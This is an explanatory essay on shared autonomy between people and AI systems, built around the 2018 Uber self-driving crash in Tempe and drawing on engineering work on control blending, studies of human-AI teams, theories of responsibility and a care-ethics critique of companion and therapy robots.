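# Shared autonomy in human-AI teams: capability, human attention and accountability

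## What it means for a person and an AI system to act together

In shared autonomy, a person and an AI system carry out a task together, and each can change what happens next. A driver who supervises a self-driving car is one example, and a doctor who accepts or rejects a diagnosis that software proposes may be another. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the two parties share, whether the pair is itself an agent, and who is accountable when it does harm. All of these questions came up after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, which is unusually well documented.

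### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

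The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | What else happened |
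|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | Radar detects her; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | |
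| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
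| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The changing labels were harmful because the software discarded an object's past positions every time it reclassified the object. A woman was walking steadily across the road, but each new label erased her history of movement, and the software treated new unknown objects as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and the operators encountered them routinely.

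Uber said it chose the braking rule to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or more abruptly than a set limit, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on and its sensors working perfectly. The simulated car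 missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its logs contain no record of activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

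The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The test programme had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Supervisors had video of every driver but rarely reviewed it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes.

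The legal consequences fell differently. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Meyer, 2019). Because local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) decided whether to prosecute the company. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley) quotes its conclusion that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

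### Who controlled the car

Control is the easiest question the crash raises, because the logs record it. Engineers speak of shared control when human and machine inputs jointly determine what a system does. Uber's car fits this definition because the software steered and set the speed, and Vasquez could override it at any moment by touching the wheel or a pedal.

From 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, the software held back the brakes, partly so that the driver could act, but the driver did not know this. For most of that second, neither the software nor the driver was doing anything about Herzberg, though nominally both could have. The engineers who wrote the braking rule had also shaped that second in advance. So a complete record of who had the controls does not settle whose action the crash was.

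### Whether driver and software formed one agent

An agent, loosely, is something that acts in pursuit of goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees. These are the capacities to represent its surroundings, have goals, attach expected values to possible behaviours, choose among them, plan, monitor its own progress, and learn when results differ from expectations. Autonomy is the capacity to do all this more or less without outside control. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include a sponge larva swimming towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner. Uber's software clearly qualifies, since it tracked objects and chose manoeuvres on the way to a destination that people had set. Calling it an agent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness or guilt.

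Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group of agents may itself be an agent, and their definition does not rule out a driver and a car. But the pair as a whole would have to represent, decide and adjust, and there is little sign that it did so in Tempe. The software had data about something in the road but did not pass them on until the last fifth of a second. Vasquez could have recognised a person at once but was looking elsewhere. Nothing checked in real time whether both the driver and the software were working. Uber added such a check only afterwards, with a camera system that alerts the driver and informs a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

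"Autonomy" also has a relational meaning, which the philosopher Max Parks adopts in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (2025). In this sense, a person is autonomous when they can live by values and projects that others recognise and support. A robot vacuum has a little autonomy in Chai and Railton's sense but none in this relational sense. One writer may therefore use "shared autonomy" to mean a division of labour, while another uses it to mean a relationship among people.

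The meaning of "team" is no more settled. On a broad definition, a human-AI team is at least one person and one AI system whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers that use the term and found five main types with surprisingly little in common. In the largest type, with 18 studies, one AI system makes recommendations and one person decides. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why the AI in these studies is more than a tool. A strict reading of the usual definition, which requires unique capabilities and an AI that people perceive as a teammate, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies in those papers.

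That definition, which comes from an earlier review, also requires team members to share intentions and awareness of the situation. Vasquez and the software shared neither, so by this standard they were never a team, which seems wrong. A definition that only successful teams can meet cannot help explain how teams fail. The broad definition works better because the software was designed to depend on the driver to act in an emergency, and the driver depended on the software to drive.

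### Who must answer

"Responsible" is the most ambiguous word in the dispute. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four meanings of "A is responsible for O".

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient to produce that outcome. This test does not rank causes, so many factors in the Tempe crash plausibly meet it, including the discarded tracking history, the braking delay and the television show. Both software and events can be responsible in this sense.

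Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties. They argue that it has no legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) want people to treat AI agents as genuine team members. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, they make the weaker claim that AI "cannot be entirely responsible" for decisions, which leaves room for partial responsibility. Porter and colleagues add that a person's role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. Vasquez's role was clear, but whether it was achievable depends on how one describes it. A driver who was watching could easily have braked for Herzberg. Staying watchful alone, shift after shift, over software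 that usually worked is harder, and the NTSB faulted Uber for failing to plan for lapses.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Crimes generally require a prohibited act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. A civil negligence claim requires a duty of care and a breach that caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Porter and colleagues cite Vasquez as a real case of a "liability sink", the nearest human operator who absorbs liability for failures that others helped to produce. They say she had "certainly been acting negligently", but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. Their objection applies only to criminal liability, since Uber settled with the family.

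Moral responsibility has two parts. An outcome is attributable to people if they helped cause it, could practically have done otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Others can then fairly ask them for their reasons. People are to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that others could expect. Porter and colleagues call this second part "accountability", although many writers use that word for answering to others in general.

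To be answerable for an action is to be the one whom those affected can ask to explain it, apologise for it and repair the harm. Someone can easily be answerable without being to blame, although the distinction is not perfectly clean, since Porter and colleagues list demands for apology among the practices of blame. An engineer who chose the one-second delay for defensible reasons may owe Herzberg's family an explanation without deserving punishment; the NTSB itself thought that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable. Vasquez could explain her phone use, but hardly the design of the braking software. Public institutions separated explanation from blame in much the same way. The NTSB explained the crash and, by regulation, assigned no blame, while the criminal court convicted one person.

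None of this settles whether a human-AI team can be held accountable as a team. In the framework of Porter and colleagues, the actors are AI systems, individual people and institutions. The framework mentions human-AI teams only as a possible later addition.

### The positions in dispute

Parks claims that autonomy is shared only when computing capability is combined with human attentiveness and a way for the people affected to hold someone to account. Parks uses attentiveness to mean that someone notices what matters to those particular people.

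Engineering accounts use a less demanding definition, treating shared autonomy as a way of dividing and blending control between person and machine, which can work well or badly regardless of who is responsible for it. Human-direction accounts hold that the AI remains a supervised partner or an instrument, so the people directing it keep the authority and the responsibility. Group-agency accounts hold that a sufficiently organised team of people and AI systems can form judgements and goals of its own, and can itself be to blame for what it does. Sceptics argue that when teams are highly autonomous, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm that someone ought to answer for.

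## The engineering view: shared autonomy as a division of control

Engineers who define shared autonomy as joint control of a system judge it by how well it works, and treat blame as a separate question. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, traces the term "shared control" to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were designing robots for work in space. Signal delays made these robots hard to steer directly, and they were too unreliable to work alone. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, also in space robotics. Some researchers have since tried to separate the two terms, but the review uses them interchangeably.

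There is a good case for stopping at this definition. A robot that damps the tremor in a surgeon's hands helps her whether or not the two together form an agent. The same is true of a robot arm that someone with little movement steers by muscle signals. Hagenow and colleagues classified 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, and assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers. The definition also helps identify things that engineers can change, such as Uber's braking delay. Two cars that fit the same philosophical description could differ greatly in how often they hit people.

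In *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, Trautman describes decades of work on human-machine teams as the allocation of functions. The person does the tasks that suit people, the machine does the rest, and machines take over more as they improve. Trautman treats blending human and machine commands as a version of the same idea. In this version, each party's contribution is hardest to separate afterwards, because the person and the machine act on the same movement at the same time.

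### Inferring the goal and blending the commands

Suppose a person is guiding a robot arm towards either a cup or a bottle, and the robot is not told which. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) split the robot's problem into predicting what the person wants and deciding how far to act on that prediction.

The simplest predictor picks whichever object is nearest to the robot's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa call it "amnesic" because it ignores how the hand got there. Their memory-based predictor assumes that people move fairly efficiently, so the probability of a route falls exponentially as its cost rises. For each object, it adds the cost of the route so far to the cost of the best remaining route, then subtracts the cost of the best route from the starting point to the object. The result is the cost of the detour the person has made if that object is the goal.

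To see the difference, suppose both predictors judge a path by its length. The hand has moved 3 units. The cup was 4 units away at the start and is now 3 away, while the bottle was 8 away and is now 5 away. If the person wants the cup, the detour is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 units. If they want the bottle, it is 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the ratio of the cup's probability to the bottle's is now e^(−2), or about 0.14. The memory-based predictor therefore gives the bottle a probability of 88 percent, although the amnesic predictor would choose the cup, which is now closer. When Dragan and Srinivasa ran both predictors on the recorded movements of eight people, the memory-based one identified the right object for significantly more of each movement.

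The robot then plans its own route to the predicted goal, which gives it a command to set beside the person's. The blending rule combines them:

u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_machine

Here u is the command that the system carries out, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The person has full control when a is 0, and the machine does when a is 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that systems that switch control back and forth are a special case in which a takes only those two values. Uber's car was roughly such a system, since a stayed at 1 until the driver touched the wheel or a pedal.

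Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that a should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. This confidence is a number, such as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. In their "timid" mode, a rises with confidence but levels off before the robot takes full control. In the "aggressive" mode, the robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

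Eight students used both modes to grasp objects, and the experimenters made the robot's initial prediction wrong in half of the tasks. A wrong prediction added about 30 seconds. The aggressive mode was slower overall, but faster on hard tasks when the prediction was right. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that it would be more efficient than the timid mode if the robot were wrong less than 16 percent of the time. Participants mostly preferred the faster mode, though some accepted a small delay with the timid mode because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they had no control. In the fuller journal paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

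### An act that neither party chose

Now put an obstacle straight ahead of a vehicle. The person steers 20 degrees left to avoid it, and the machine steers 20 degrees right. Counting left as negative, equal weights give

u = 0.5 · (−20) + 0.5 · 20 = 0

and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Either command alone would have missed it. Nor is the trouble peculiar to equal weights. The rule here reduces to u = 40a − 20, so if the vehicle must turn at least 10 degrees to get past, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 produces a collision.

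This happens because the safe directions lie in two separate groups, one on each side, and an average of two safe directions can fall in the gap between them. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) proves more generally that linear blending is suboptimal whenever the person or the machine has several distinct good options. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports the same failure in simulation, where even a nearly perfect human operator collided because the robot was aiming for the other side. Dragan and Srinivasa had proved that users can escape any standstill that blending produces, unless the machine always exactly opposes them, but their theorem does not rule out collisions.

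One remedy is to stop choosing a single goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, gave their system a probability for every possible goal and had it score each action by its expected cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after that action)

Calculating the best action exactly is intractable because the system would have to plan for everything it might later learn about the person's intentions. Javdani and colleagues therefore had it plan as though all uncertainty would disappear after the next step, and added a penalty for departing from the person's command. This planner can help before it has any confidence about the goal. If the cup and the bottle both lie ahead, the arm moves forward at once because that helps with either. The blending system the researchers compared it with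 waits until the arm is near one of them.

Averaging costs also differs from averaging commands. If the planner counts the cost of a collision, driving straight at the obstacle scores badly under every goal, so the planner should avoid it. Javdani and colleagues did not test this, because their experiment used a simple cost based on distance. Ten people with experience in robotics picked up three objects with each system. They were significantly faster with the planner and gave it less input. Yet on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer planning), their average answer was 2.9. This preference for blending was not statistically significant in so small a group, but it surprised Javdani and colleagues, since the users recognised that they could work faster with the planner. One user disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Judging shared autonomy by performance therefore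 requires deciding whether a sense of control counts as part of performance.

### Current systems

Blending remains common. Hagenow and colleagues found it in 32 of the 195 papers they reviewed, second only to optimisation methods, which appeared in 41. Large language models first appeared in their sample in 2024, in three papers. Engineers mostly use them to set high-level tasks or to infer from speech what a person wants.

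A recent answer to the obstacle problem keeps blending and checks the result afterwards. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a system for robot arms that reduces the machine's weight as the two commands diverge, then passes the blend through a safety filter. The filter tracks h, the distance from the arm to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. It permits a movement only if

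(change in h) + K(h) ≥ 0

where K(h) is an allowance that shrinks to zero as h does. Far from an obstacle the arm may approach quickly. At the edge of the margin it may not approach at all.

In practice, the filter works in small time steps and allows some contacts. In a simulated shelf task whose planned path deliberately grazed the frame, the arm averaged 44 collisions with no obstacle avoidance, 19 when collisions were only penalized, and 17 with the filter. With moving obstacles, the filter was no better than the penalty at reducing the number of collisions (2.1 with the filter, 1.6 with the penalty), but its contacts were shorter and shallower.

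Ten people then used the system in virtual reality. Machine assistance without the filter tended to increase collisions, and adding the filter reduced them. But the fewest collisions occurred when people steered with the filter on and no other assistance. By the engineers' own standard, this suggests that the safety came from the filter and that sharing control reduced it. Guler and colleagues treat these results as trends because the group was small. Groups of this size are normal in the field. Among the papers in the Hagenow review that tested more than two people, the median was ten, and 41 papers tested fewer than two.

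### When attention changes what a command means

The blending rule has no term for whether the person is paying attention, and Uber's one-second braking delay took no account of it either.

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes attention in its model. One party proposes an action and the other evaluates it before the system carries anything out. An "interpretation function" determines the type of outcome from both parties' moves and the current levels of autonomy and attention. If the robot suggests crossing a bridge and the person is attentive, the outcome is advice, which the person accepts or rejects. If attention is low, the same suggestion can count as a failed exchange and trigger a recovery routine. Attention here means only the capacity to evaluate a proposal, which is much narrower than attentiveness in Parks's sense.

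Their main example is a choice among three bridges.

| Bridge | Immediate payoff to the human | Immediate payoff to the robot | Later payoff | Chance of the later payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 80% |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150 | 99% |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112 | 90% |

The human is short-sighted and multiplies later rewards by 0.2, while the robot multiplies them by 0.99. Acting alone, the human takes the first bridge, worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6, and the robot takes the third, worth about 120. If the robot instead advises the second bridge and the human accepts, Shekhar and colleagues value the result at about 132. If the human refuses, the result is the first bridge, worth 16.6. The advice is therefore worth about 126 with an attentive human who accepts 95 percent of the time, and about 40 with an inattentive one who accepts 20 percent of the time. Advising is better than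 full autonomy once the chance of acceptance reaches roughly 90 percent.

That threshold depends heavily on whose payoffs count, and the mathematics does not determine whose should. The 120 for full autonomy is the robot's payoff, but the 132 for accepted advice is the human's. If all outcomes are scored by the human's payoffs, with later payoffs given the robot's weight of 0.99, full autonomy is worth only about 85 and the first bridge about 23. Advice is then the better choice if the chance that the human accepts it is above about 57 percent.

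Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model on a small grid with a simulated human, whose attention they set on a five-step scale. Just above the second bridge, the chance that the human would accept advice to cross rose from 47 percent at the lowest attention to 86 percent at the highest, and the best advice changed from "go left" to "cross". Because the human was simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether real people's attention works this way or whether a robot could measure it well enough to use it.

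A person can also watch closely and still misjudge what a machine will do next. Researchers discuss this as a problem of team situation awareness. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, define individual situation awareness by three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen. A team has situation awareness when its members' perceptions, interpretations and projections agree well enough for them to coordinate. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected Herzberg but failed at comprehension and projection, while Vasquez did not perceive her until it was too late.

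Human teams usually build this awareness by working together, comparing what they expected with what happened, and correcting their understanding of one another. Lou and colleagues argue that agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out long sequences of actions, weakens that process. An agent can change its plan midway, and its fluent explanations may have little evidence behind them. An update or stored memories of past interactions can also change its behaviour between sessions, so what a person has learned about it may no longer hold. They also warn that shared awareness can coexist with a loss of oversight, as when someone follows and approves every step but no longer determines where the steps lead. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer a research agenda rather than measurements.

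### Fixed and adjustable autonomy

If human attention and circumstances vary, a system might do better by varying its own autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the traditional ten-level scale of autonomy in 1978. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer that offers no help at level 1, allows the human a limited time to veto its action at level 6, and ignores the human at level 10. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has objected that a single scale wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control, and prefers to rate the two separately.

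*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) directly compares fixed and adjustable autonomy. Fifty people played a computer game in which they and an AI agent sorted deliveries in an office. Only the human could pick up documents and only the agent could fetch labels, so neither could finish alone. Ten people worked with an agent that took no initiative, ten each with agents of low, moderate and high autonomy, and ten with an agent that changed its level of autonomy according to rules. For example, the adjustable agent answered the doorbell unasked when the human could not see it, but asked for instructions when unsure which label the human needed. In the moderate, high and adjustable conditions, the agent could question a human command once but then had to obey.

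Teams with the adjustable agent averaged 220 points, while teams with agents fixed at one of four levels of autonomy, from none to high, averaged 206, 197, 203 and 211. None of the differences in score was statistically significant, although the abstract says that team performance was best with the adjustable agent. Its lead over the high-autonomy agent was about 9 points, and scores within each group typically varied by more than 30. The number of deliveries accepted did differ significantly between the high and adjustable agents and the other three. People also gave those two agents about half as many commands as they gave the agents with little or no autonomy. The experiment therefore supports letting an agent take some initiative in a low-stakes task, but it gives only weak support to the idea that adjusting the level of autonomy is better than keeping it high.

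### Whether teams beat their best member

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 empirical studies, describe the purpose of teaming as achieving results beyond what people or agents can manage alone. The usual name for this is complementarity. A team shows it when

team performance > the better of (human alone, AI alone)

This test is demanding because a team can do much better than the unaided human and still fail it. Suppose an AI system gets 80 cases in 100 right and a person gets 70 right. The person reviews the system's answers, corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes, and wrongly overrules 12 of its correct answers. The team scores 78, which is better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. Complementarity requires the person to correct more answers than they spoil. If the person accepts every answer, which is the extreme form of automation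 bias, the team scores 80 and only matches the system.

A meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Gao and colleagues summarise, found that human-AI teams did not on average outperform the better of the human and the AI working alone. Teams did beat their best member in content-creation tasks, but the gains were less pronounced in decision tasks. One plausible reason is that both parties can add to a text, whereas the second party to a decision can do little except agree or overrule.

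These results come from older AI systems. A stronger system scores higher on its own, which gives the team a higher score to beat and leaves fewer mistakes for a person to catch. In the example above, a system that got 95 cases right would leave only five to correct, so a reviewer who overruled six correct answers would make the result worse even after fixing all five errors. Complementarity then depends on whether people can recognise the few cases in which they know better than the system.

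The experiments on shared control could not show that the team was better than its best member, because none of them measured how well the machine would have done the same task by itself. Javdani and colleagues compared two kinds of assistance, Guler and colleagues compared assisted with unassisted people, and neither party could finish the office game alone.

### Who answers for a blended command

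Even if a team passed every such test, its score would not show who should explain a collision to the person it injured. In the obstacle example, a complete log would contain both steering commands and the weight at every instant. An engineer could use it to explain the collision and to calculate that a weight of 0.2 would have sent the vehicle 12 degrees left and past the obstacle. But the log would not identify anyone answerable for the collision, because the person and the machine both gave safe steering commands and whoever set the weights was not in the vehicle.

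Engineers can reply that this is a requirement to add to a system, not a reason to change the definition of shared autonomy. A bridge is still a bridge even if nobody has agreed to maintain it. Wang and colleagues hold that in fields such as healthcare and aviation, people must keep final authority over decisions, and agents should pass complex or ambiguous ones to human experts. Gao and colleagues likewise hold that human operators should set basic goals and make critical decisions, however advanced the agent is.

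The reply is fair as a point about definitions, and for some systems it also holds in practice. When a machine proposes an action and a person approves it, the person has a chance to refuse, and there is a record that they did not. Blending gives the person no such chance. The students who followed Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive robot while believing they were steering could not have used a final say, because they did not know there was anything to overrule. Even an operator who does have the final say can explain only their own steering, not a blending weight that someone else chose months earlier.

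## A care-based view: someone must notice and someone must answer

For Parks, having someone who can explain is part of what it means to share autonomy, whereas an engineer can treat a missing explanation as one more requirement to add to a system. Parks works from the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that starts from the fact that everyone depends on other people for part of their life. On this view, acting morally means noticing, interpreting and meeting particular people's needs, often in relationships where one side is much more vulnerable than the other.

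### What theories of control leave out

According to Parks, most discussions of machine autonomy start from a model in the philosophy of action, in which one rational subject forms an intention, acts on it and bears responsibility for the outcome. When an AI system is involved, writers tend to keep this model and ask only whether the person or the algorithm is in control. He objects that they then consider whether an event went well or badly but ignore what it meant to the people involved. A car that minimises expected deaths might sacrifice a passenger who never agreed to the policy. A companion robot might respond skilfully to a lonely woman's moods while taking the place of her human visitors. Both systems would be working as designed. Parks argues that no adjustment to the existing model, such as adding the passenger's preferences or another ethical rule to what the system optimises,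 would capture what is missing, because the omissions are "structural, not parametric".

This is too hasty in the passenger's case, because Parks himself proposes a setting that she would choose in advance, such as protecting the occupants or minimising harm overall. The proposal also fits awkwardly with a theory about vulnerable people, because the pedestrian gets no such choice, and Parks points out elsewhere that the risks of self-driving cars often fall on pedestrians, cyclists and couriers. His evidence about what people would choose doesn't help either, because he cites a simulator study by Lucifora and colleagues as finding that people lean towards utilitarian choices in the moment, and two pages later as finding that drivers under time pressure protect the passenger.

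The objection is stronger in the case of the companion robot. If the problem is that the robot displaces visitors, making it more sensitive to the woman's moods could make that worse.

### Three questions to ask of any system

Parks borrows the philosopher Virginia Held's idea that care begins with attentiveness to another person's particular need. He thinks many AI failures come from inattention rather than malice or poor optimisation. He describes the Tempe crash as a case in which sensors detected Herzberg but nobody noticed a vulnerable person.

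His second source is Eva Feder Kittay, who emphasises that dependence runs in chains. A child depends on a carer, and the carer depends on wages, recognition and rest. When a machine replaces one link, the rest of the chain shifts, often without anyone noticing. One should therefore ask who gains free time, whose work disappears and whose safety comes first. He takes the relational idea of autonomy from Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar and ties it to answerability. He holds that a decision damages people's autonomy if no recognisable human is answerable for it, even when total welfare rises.

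These ideas give him three checks:

- Is someone or something attentively present to concrete need?
- How does the system change who depends on whom?
- Can the people affected hold a recognisable agent to account?

The checks do not quite match his definition of genuine shared autonomy, which requires computing capability, human attentiveness and a channel for accountability. The definition adds capability but omits dependence, which the checks cover. Suppose a nurse reads a companion robot's logs every day and its maker runs an excellent complaints office. The arrangement could meet the definition even if the robot's user slowly stopped seeing her friends, a problem that only the check on dependence would reveal.

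A second mismatch is that the first check allows "something" to be attentive, whereas the definition requires a human. Parks supports the human requirement partly by saying that sensors may not register the difference between a stroller and a shopping cart. This is a weak argument because AI models that interpret images can now easily tell the two apart.

Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, offer a deeper reason. They build on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people act intentionally when they know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. They argue that giving such reasons presupposes someone else who can understand and challenge them. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan, but can defer to a captain who knows it and shares the purpose. Zhang and Varshney hold that nobody can defer to an AI system in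 this way because it is not conscious, and conclude that AI should support relationships between people instead of replacing them. Their argument depends on the premise that AI is not conscious, which they assert in the body of the paper and then list among the problems for future research.

Parks's argument can rest on a weaker claim. An AI system might notice a need well but own nothing to compensate anyone with, and lack the standing to make an apology count. So the case for requiring a human is stronger for answering than for noticing.

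### Four phases of care and two kinds of robot

Parks takes a more detailed checklist from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four phases. He applies the phases to QT, a child-sized humanoid robot used in therapy with autistic children, and to companion robots sold to adults, such as ElliQ.

| Phase of care | Question | QT with a therapist | Commercial companion robot |
|---|---|---|---|
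| Caring about (attentiveness) | Who notices the need? | The therapist watches for fidgeting or averted eyes and adjusts the robot's prompts | Sensors send emotional data to company servers, which serve engagement targets |
| Caring for (responsibility) | Whose job is it to respond? | The therapist's, under a professional code and with the parents' continuing consent | Unclear, because caregivers cannot alter the device and makers disclaim liability |
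| Care giving (competence) | Can the response meet the need without eroding human skill? | The robot's gestures support the therapist, who keeps the skill | The robot professes understanding that it lacks |
| Care receiving (responsiveness) | Can the person show whether the care is working? | The child shows boredom or frustration and the therapist changes the session | Distress becomes more data, and nobody apologises or changes anything |

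The phases help locate a failure. A driver who trusts self-driving software too much, for example, fails at the second phase, because he no longer treats intervening as his job.

The table compares the robots unevenly, though, because it sets the recommended use of one product against the sales material and legal disclaimers of others. In practice, a therapist could use QT carelessly, and a man with a companion robot could have a daughter who checks every week how he is getting on with it.

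### What trials of these robots have found

Parks writes that "multi-site trials" of QT found more eye contact and turn-taking with human therapists after several sessions. The review he cites, *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, does not support this. Puglisi, Caprì and colleagues (2022) found only two studies of QT's effectiveness. They describe the evidence from one as restricted, while the other reported improvements in attention, imitation and repetitive behaviour. They also list the lack of clinical trials among the robot's drawbacks.

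QT is not always used with a therapist, and Puglisi and colleagues note that its developers designed it for homes as well as clinics. In December 2025, the Luxembourg Institute of Health's *LuxAI, LIH and University of Birmingham launch the first large-scale study* (2025) announced a ten-month trial of a robot-led programme in the homes of 69 families with autistic children aged two and a half to four and a half, due to finish by the end of 2026. According to the announcement, the long-term effectiveness of such robots has "never been systematically examined". At home, parents would have to do the noticing and responding that Parks credits to the therapist, so his favourable verdict on QT does not automatically apply there.

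The evidence on similar robots is thin. Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) reviews 34 randomised trials. Five of them, with 151 autistic children in total, contributed to an estimate for social and communication skills. Children who used robots did better by 0.45 standard deviations on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the true effect could be anything from real harm to a very large benefit. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. HealthDay's *Robot-Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial by Daniel David and colleagues with 69 children, in which twelve sessions of robot-assisted therapy in a clinic did as well as conventional treatment. That suggests a robot can fit into therapy without making it worse, though Parks describes an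 improvement.

His argument depends most on whether skills practised with a robot carry over to people. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used Qrobot, a commercial social robot. They randomly assigned the children to keep the robot at home or give it up. Over eight weeks, continued access reduced anxiety, but the children who gave the robot up improved more in social motivation, in understanding emotions and in empathic behaviour towards caregivers and other children.

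This is the best support for his worry about displacement, and it comes from a trial published after his paper. But Meng and colleagues warn that families may have changed other things when they stopped using the robot, such as how much parents did with their children, and the researchers kept no logs of how the children spent their time. The trial also had no group of children who had never used the robot, so the earlier use may have held the children back or prepared them for the progress they made once it ended.

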